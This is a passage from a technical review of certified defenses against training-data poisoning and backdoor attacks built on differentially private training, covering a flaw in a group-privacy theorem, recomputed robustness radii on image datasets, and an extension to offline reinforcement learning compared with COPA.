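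A finite number of models also limits the radius. Even if all 1,000 models predict the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability at 99.9% confidence is only about 0.993, so another label could have a probability of up to 0.007. With a privacy loss of 0.02 per changed example, the radius could not exceed 123, however easy the input was.

The defender can also average the models' scores instead of counting their labels. Suppose every model gives an image a score of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". Counting ignores each model's uncertainty and gives "cat" all the votes, so it certifies a much larger radius here than averaging, which gives 0.6 against 0.4. Liu and colleagues found that counting gave larger radii when the models were moderately confident about an input, while averaging did better when they were very confident.

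The same form of certificate works for average scores, but it needs a separate proof because an average score is not the probability of an outcome. For scores between 0 and 1, Liu and colleagues use Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, to show that the same Rényi formula for $K$ holds.

### Theorem 8

All of this requires a privacy guarantee for $r$ changes. Simple group privacy provides a valid one, but it is looser than necessary. When $\delta$ is positive, the failure probability also grows so quickly with $r$ that the defender must start from an extremely small $\delta$, where numerical errors become a problem.

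Liu and colleagues instead tried to work out the cost of $r$ changes directly from the way each step samples its batch. A batch contains none of $r$ poisoned examples with probability $(1-q)^r$, so it contains at least one with probability

$$q'=1-(1-q)^r$$

Theorem 8 treats the whole group as one example that enters the batch with probability $q'$. For MNIST and $r=50$, $q'$ is about 0.10. In each step, the theorem's bound is the larger of the two Rényi divergences, one in each direction, between

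$$\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-q')\,\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)+q'\,\mathcal N(1,\sigma^2)$$

The first distribution is the noise around the clean sum. In the second, the sum moves by 1 whenever the batch contains at least one poisoned example. Mironov, Talwar and Zhang proved this bound for a single example in 2019, with $q$ in place of $q'$, and Liu and colleagues extended the proof to groups.

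### The objection

Three years later, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* identified a mistake in this extension. A batch may contain several poisoned examples. The limit on gradient length applies to each example separately, so if the gradients of $k$ poisoned examples point in the same direction, they can move the sum by $k$.

The proof of the supporting theorem in the appendix of *Enhancing the Antidote* mistakenly assumes that the sum changes by at most 1 between any two datasets that differ in up to $r$ examples. DP-SGD guarantees this only for datasets that differ in one example. For $r$ examples, the correct limit is $r$. The March 2024 version of the paper still contains this mistake.

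The case $q=1$, in which every example takes part in every step, makes the problem obvious. Then $q'=1$ for any $r$, and Theorem 8 gives

$$\frac{\alpha}{2\sigma^2}$$

per step, whether the attacker adds one example or a thousand. But $r$ added examples with aligned gradients move the sum by $r$, and the Gaussian formula gives

$$\frac{\alpha r^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

With ten poisoned examples, the true privacy loss is 100 times what the theorem allows, so the theorem is false, not just unproven.

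A defender could satisfy the assumption by limiting each gradient to length $1/r$ while keeping the noise the same. But this would amount to multiplying the noise by $r$, and a model trained with that much noise might learn very little.

### Counting the poisoned examples correctly

If each of $r$ inserted examples enters the batch independently, the number that do so follows a binomial distribution. In the worst case, the noisy sum therefore has the distribution

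$$\sum_{k=0}^{r}\Pr[k]\;\mathcal N(k,\sigma^2),\qquad k\sim\text{Binomial}(r,\,q)$$

With $k$ poisoned examples in the batch, the center moves by $k$. Theorem 8 puts all the terms from $k=1$ upwards at 1.

This description was already available when Liu and colleagues revised their paper. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) notes that, for a group of examples, DP-SGD acts like a Gaussian mechanism whose sensitivity is a binomial random variable. In *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, Ganesh (2024) turned this into a procedure for computing group guarantees and argued that these guarantees are the best possible in general.

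An attacker can also delete examples, which puts a similar mixture, shifted in the opposite direction, on the clean side of the comparison. To certify a radius of $R$, the defender must check all $R+1$ ways of splitting $R$ changes into insertions and deletions. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* does this with mixtures from *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (2024), and combines the steps numerically using privacy profiles.

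An appendix to the 2026 paper also repairs Theorem 8 within Rényi accounting. The repair keeps $q'$ but replaces the noise level $\sigma$ with $\sigma/r$, which is equivalent to assuming that the sum moves by the full $r$ whenever a batch contains any poisoned examples. The bound is valid but extremely conservative, because a batch that contains one of 50 poisoned examples will rarely contain the other 49.

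For $\alpha=2$, one can calculate the three costs directly. If $k$ and $j$ are independent draws from the binomial distribution, the divergence of the mixture from the clean noise is

$$D_2=\ln \mathbb E\bigl[e^{kj/\sigma^2}\bigr]$$

The table gives the cost of one step for $\sigma=3$, a noise level that Liu and colleagues used on MNIST, and $q=128/60{,}000$.

| Inserted examples | Theorem 8 (invalid) | Binomial mixture | Repaired bound with $\sigma/r$ |
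|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000052 | 0.000054 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 0.00120 | 0.00135 | 273 |
| 150 | 0.0088 | 655 | 2,497 |

At ten insertions, Theorem 8 is almost right, since a batch very rarely contains two of the ten. At 50, the true privacy loss is about 12% higher than the theorem's figure. The repaired bound is useless in both cases at this order, because the privacy loss adds up over thousands of training steps.

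The 655 in the last row comes almost entirely from the possibility that all 150 poisoned examples land in the same batch, which has a probability of about 1 in $10^{400}$. If that happened, the sum would move by 50 standard deviations, and a Rényi divergence of order 2 gives enormous weight to such an outcome. A lower $\alpha$ reduces that weight. A privacy profile avoids the problem by including events this rare in $\delta$, which barely increases it.

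The 2026 paper also observes that when $\sigma/q$ is large, a step is much like adding ordinary Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma/q$. By this approximation, the privacy loss from 150 insertions would be about 0.011 per step, 29% more than Theorem 8 gives. The radii that Liu and colleagues computed at this noise level may therefore be fairly close to what a defender could prove. But the approximation doesn't prove them, and it doesn't hold in every setting they used. For one CIFAR-10 network they set $\sigma$ to 0.2, so two aligned examples in a batch could move the sum by ten standard deviations.

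### The parts that remain valid

The error doesn't affect Theorem 10, which works with any valid guarantee for $r$ changes. Algorithm 1 also works once its binary search uses a correct group bound. The defender doesn't have to retrain anything, because the correction changes only the radius computed from the estimated probabilities.

Several valid bounds now exist. Besides the binomial mixtures, *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (2024) gives closed formulas for the group privacy loss of the sampled Gaussian mechanism under Rényi differential privacy. The objection does not apply to the certificates that Liu and colleagues computed with standard group privacy.

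The main Rényi results of Liu and colleagues use Theorem 8, so those radii are unproven. A particular radius might still be correct, but someone would have to recompute it with a valid bound to know. As of December 2026, they do not appear to have published a reply or a correction.

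## What the certificates achieved in experiments, 2023 to 2026

### The image tests of 2023

Liu and colleagues tested their certificate on three collections of small images: the MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing in the same format) and CIFAR-10. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they trained 1,000 copies of LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, on the full training set. For CIFAR-10, they trained 500 copies each of a simple network and the larger ResNet-18 on sets of 10,000 images.

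On Fashion-MNIST, certified accuracy at a radius of 80 was 52.21%, compared with at most 27.23% for the earlier methods. The median radius was 56% larger than with bagging, and the largest radius was 130% larger. On CIFAR-10, the version that averages the models' scores doubled the largest radius of the earlier methods. All of these radii depend on Theorem 8, which is faulty, so they are unproven.

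The comparison also depends on how Liu and colleagues set up the competing methods. Every method used the same network. They gave bagging the same number of models as their own method and adjusted the size of its subsamples until the two methods' accuracy without an attack matched. This is sensible, but it doesn't account for computing time. Each of their 1,000 models trains on all 60,000 images, whereas a bagged model trains on a small subsample. The privacy guarantee of Ma and colleagues could use the same trained models, but it covers only average accuracy.

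More noise gives larger radii and lower accuracy on clean data. Using a larger share of the data in each step makes the radii smaller. Liu and colleagues had to search over combinations of noise, sampling rate and gradient limit to find good settings.

One can estimate the tradeoff with the approximation from *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks*, which treats each step as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma/q$. Training for $E$ passes over the data takes $E/q$ steps. Together they act like a single dose of noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{qE}$, and the usual certificate for Gaussian noise gives

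$$r\approx\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{qE}}\Bigl[\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Bigr]$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the top two labels, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point with a fraction $p$ of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. Doubling the noise doubles the radius, and doubling the number of passes cuts the radius by 29%.

Liu and colleagues made the Fashion-MNIST comparison at $\sigma=3$. By this formula, a radius of 80 is possible after one pass if about 89% of the models agree and the rest choose the runner-up. Even if all the models agree, the radius after one pass cannot be much more than 160. After four passes, a radius of 80 would require nearly all 1,000 models to agree.

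That ceiling makes the claim of doubling earlier results look weaker. Levine and Feizi had reported a median radius of 448 on MNIST for DPA with 1,200 parts. Liu and colleagues attribute the differences from the original papers to using one network for all methods. Their method's advantage over DPA may therefore hold for LeNet-5 but not for the networks that suit DPA best.

### The 2026 recomputation

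*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* reports a new comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, was trained further using DP-SGD with $\sigma=3$ and batches of 128. The main tests used eight passes over the data, and others used up to 15. The paper computes certificates with Theorem 8, with its own repaired version of that theorem, and with privacy profiles, which track the privacy loss more precisely. The comparison also includes DPA, trained with 100 parts on CIFAR-10 and with 100, 150 and 200 parts on MNIST.

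The reported certified accuracy was higher with privacy profiles than with the accounting of Liu and colleagues. The Rényi method loses a lot when it converts a divergence into limits on probabilities. At this noise level, that loss is bigger than the error in Theorem 8, which underestimates the attacker and so should make the radii too large.

To show the size of the effect, the table gives the radius calculated for the MNIST settings when the models split 90% to 10% or 99% to 1% on an image. The calculation ignores the uncertainty from training a limited number of models.

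| Method | Radius at 90% to 10% | Radius at 99% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, Theorem 8 (invalid) | 19 | 33 |
| DP-SGD, repaired Rényi bound | 3 | 4 |
| DP-SGD, Gaussian approximation | 29 | 53 |
| DPA with 100 parts | 40 | 49 |

Exact accounting with privacy profiles would give values a few percent below those from the Gaussian approximation, so the 52.21% on Fashion-MNIST would probably still hold. A defender who only applied the repair, however, would lose nearly all of it.

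The CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 are the least reliable of the 2023 figures. The Gaussian approximation is reliable only when $\sigma/q$ is large, where $q$ is the batch's share of the training images. Liu and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.2$ with batches of 128 from 10,000 images, which gives a ratio of about 16. The ratio for the digits is 1,400, partly because a batch of 128 is a much smaller share of 60,000 images.

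DPA with 100 parts certifies a larger radius than DP-SGD when 90% of the votes agree, and a slightly smaller one when 99% do. With 200 parts, DPA's radii would double. In practice the two methods' votes split differently, because each DPA model trains on only 300 to 600 digits, while each DP-SGD model trains on all of them with added noise. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet helps both methods, but the certificates then don't cover poisoned ImageNet images.

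The same researchers also computed certificates against backdoor attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, combining the privacy profile of Gaussian noise on the test image with that of DP-SGD or DPA. To include DPA, they treated it as a procedure that picks one of its $N$ parts at random and uses the model trained on that part. An attacker who makes $R$ changes can corrupt at most $R$ parts, so the profile of the combination is

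$$\delta_{\text{both}}(\varepsilon)=\frac{R}{N}+\Bigl(1-\frac{R}{N}\Bigr)\,\delta_{\text{test}}(\varepsilon)$$

where $\delta_{\text{test}}$ is the profile of the noise on the test image.

### Learning from recorded behavior

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), with Rubinstein again as last author, extended the method to offline reinforcement learning in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In this setting, a program learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, from recordings of earlier behavior, without trying any actions itself during training. Each recorded step, called a transition, consists of a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. A full sequence of transitions, such as one complete game, is a trajectory.

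An attacker who edits finished recordings can change individual transitions without affecting the others. Interfering while the data are being collected can change everything that happens afterwards in the same game, so Liu and colleagues count whole trajectories for that attack. The learner uses DP-SGD to defend against changed transitions. To defend against changed trajectories, it computes one update from each sampled trajectory, limits the size of that update, and adds noise to the average.

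The defender can then certify a single action or the policy's overall performance. To certify an action, the defender trains many policies, takes their votes in a given state, and applies the same test as for image labels. This certificate is useful when one wrong action could be disastrous.

For overall performance, suppose that the total reward always lies between 0 and $b$, and let $J$ be its average over the randomness of both training and the environment. If the training is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private for all $r$ changes together, then

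$$J(\text{poisoned})\ge e^{-\varepsilon}\bigl(J(\text{clean})-b\delta\bigr)$$

The proof writes the average reward as a sum over thresholds:

$$J=\int_0^b\Pr[\text{reward}>t]\,dt$$

Differential privacy limits how far an attack can reduce each of these probabilities, and adding up the limits gives the bound. With $\delta=0$, the policy keeps at least half its reward if $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.69. Liu and colleagues used a similar bound for Rényi differential privacy in their main results.

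The defender has to estimate the clean reward by playing. Liu and colleagues trained 50 policies and had each play ten games. Their statistical method treats the 500 results as independent and allows for an error of about 9% of $b$ at 99.9% confidence. But the ten games played by each policy share its training noise. If only the 50 policies count as independent, the allowed error rises to 28% of $b$.

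### Comparison with COPA

The main competitor was a method in *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) that applies DPA to trajectories. Policies trained on separate parts of the recordings vote on every action. To certify the total reward, the method finds the actions an attacker could make win the vote at each step, follows every resulting course of the game, and takes the lowest total reward. This works only if the same action always has the same effect, and the number of courses grows exponentially with the length of the game.

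Liu and colleagues compared the methods on two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout. COPA split the training data into 50 parts. The table shows results for policies trained with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action. Each radius is a number of trajectories and applies to a single action.

| Game | Training | Reward without attack | Mean radius | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
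| Freeway | no noise | 20.1 | none | none |
| Freeway | $\sigma=2$ | 16.6 | 58.7 | 66 |
| Freeway | $\sigma=3$ | 16.0 | 102.4 | 136 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 13 |
| Breakout | no noise | 385.4 | none | none |
| Breakout | $\sigma=1$ | 366.6 | 3.2 | 98 |
| Breakout | $\sigma=1.5$ | 320.8 | 7.6 | 99 |
| Breakout | $\sigma=2$ | 268.4 | 16.9 | 117 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 | 25 |

The fairest comparison is at similar rewards, with $\sigma=2$ for Freeway and $\sigma=1.5$ for Breakout. Both methods then reduce the reward by around a sixth. The noisy policies' reported mean radius is almost six times COPA's on Freeway, but only slightly larger on Breakout. With C51, another learning algorithm, the rewards on Breakout are not similar, at 270.4 for the noisy policies and 330.1 for COPA.

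The choice of baseline also favored the new method. A vote among 50 policies can certify at most 25 changes, and the vote reached that limit on Breakout. Liu and colleagues wrote that they used COPA's simplest voting rule because the variants performed about equally well on single actions. But Wu and colleagues had found that combining votes from several recent steps gave better certificates on Freeway. The two groups may also count changes differently. Wu and colleagues count a replaced trajectory as two, whereas Liu and colleagues list an alteration as one.

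### The claim of 7%

The abstract of the 2025 paper reports that performance drops by no more than 50% with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% in earlier work. Both poisoning percentages are for Freeway, where the new method's exact figure is 7.17%, or 70 of the dataset's 976 trajectories. But 0.008% of 976 is less than a tenth of one trajectory.

COPA's percentage therefore cannot refer to this dataset, because a single trajectory makes up 0.008% only if there are about 12,500 in total. Either the figure refers to a much larger dataset or it is wrong. Liu and colleagues don't say which dataset they used. The Breakout comparison, 2.05% against 0.0075%, has the same problem.

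The guarantees also differ, so the ratio of almost 900 between 7.17% and 0.008% doesn't measure how much better the new method is. COPA's guarantee covers the reward in one particular game, and it reaches only 400 steps of Freeway because the number of courses the game could take grows as it goes on. The highest reward COPA could certify there was 5. The new method's guarantee covers the average reward over full games of 2,000 steps. The new method can also handle random environments and continuous actions, which COPA cannot, and that is an advance whatever the percentages.

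The 7% also applies only to whole trajectories. Liu and colleagues report that a policy can tolerate about ten times as many changes when the attacker edits individual transitions. For Freeway, that would be around 700 transitions out of 2 million, or 0.035% of the data.

It is unclear whether the 2025 results depend on Theorem 8. The paper cites the 2023 certificate but gives no formula for how the privacy loss grows with the number of changes. Its published settings allow a rough check.

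The radii for changed transitions look plausible. Each batch holds 32 of the 2 million transitions, so it rarely contains two poisoned ones. One pass over the data takes 62,500 steps, and at $\sigma=2$ the noise summed over those steps has a standard deviation of 500 times the gradient limit. The mean radius on Freeway was 145.5 transitions. That many poisoned transitions could shift the summed gradients by about 146 times the limit, well below the standard deviation of the noise.

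The trajectory results are much harder to explain. With batches of 32 out of 976 trajectories, one pass takes only about 30 steps. Even at $\sigma=3$, the highest noise level in the tests, the noise over those steps has a standard deviation of about 16. Seventy poisoned trajectories could shift the total by 70, more than four standard deviations. This shift can reduce a probability of 99% to about 3%, so no valid certificate could guarantee half the reward. Under Theorem 8, the privacy loss would be about 1.4 after one pass, twice what halving the reward allows, so the theorem doesn't explain the figure either.

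The 7.17% is probably wrong, unless the batch size of 32 refers to something other than whole trajectories. Another result in the paper also suggests an error. With ordinary $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ accounting instead of Rényi accounting, the mean Freeway radius at $\sigma=2$ falls from 58.7 trajectories to 0.7.

Liu and colleagues also attacked their own defense in Half Cheetah, a simulation of a running robot. At $\sigma=2$ the policies earned an average of 87.0 without an attack. Reversing the sign of every reward in 10% of the trajectories reduced this to 68.5, compared with a certified minimum of 48.8. Doing so in 20% reduced it to 61.0, compared with a certified minimum of 23.2. The defense worked well against this attack, but the attack wasn't designed to defeat it, so the results don't confirm the minimums, which depend on the same doubtful trajectory accounting.

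### Cost and limits

In 2023, Liu and colleagues wrote that adding noise hardly slows the training of a single model, so the extra computation comes from training many models. In 2025 they used 50 policies instead of 1,000 models, which saves computation but weakens the certificates. With three possible actions, even a unanimous vote of 50 shows only that the leading action has a probability of at least about 85%.

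*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* lists the same drawback, along with the loss of accuracy. It adds that a defender can train the models in parallel and compute the certificates before deploying the system.

For reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues suggest varying the noise during training instead of keeping it constant. They also want a single training method that protects against both changed transitions and changed trajectories. At present, a defender has to choose one of these protections before training.

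Wu and colleagues warn users not to trust a certificate blindly when an attacker could change many trajectories or tamper with the training algorithm. They advise checking whether the assumed limit on the attacker fits the situation. None of the certificates can establish that limit, so the defender has to justify it using what they know about where the data came from and who could have changed them.
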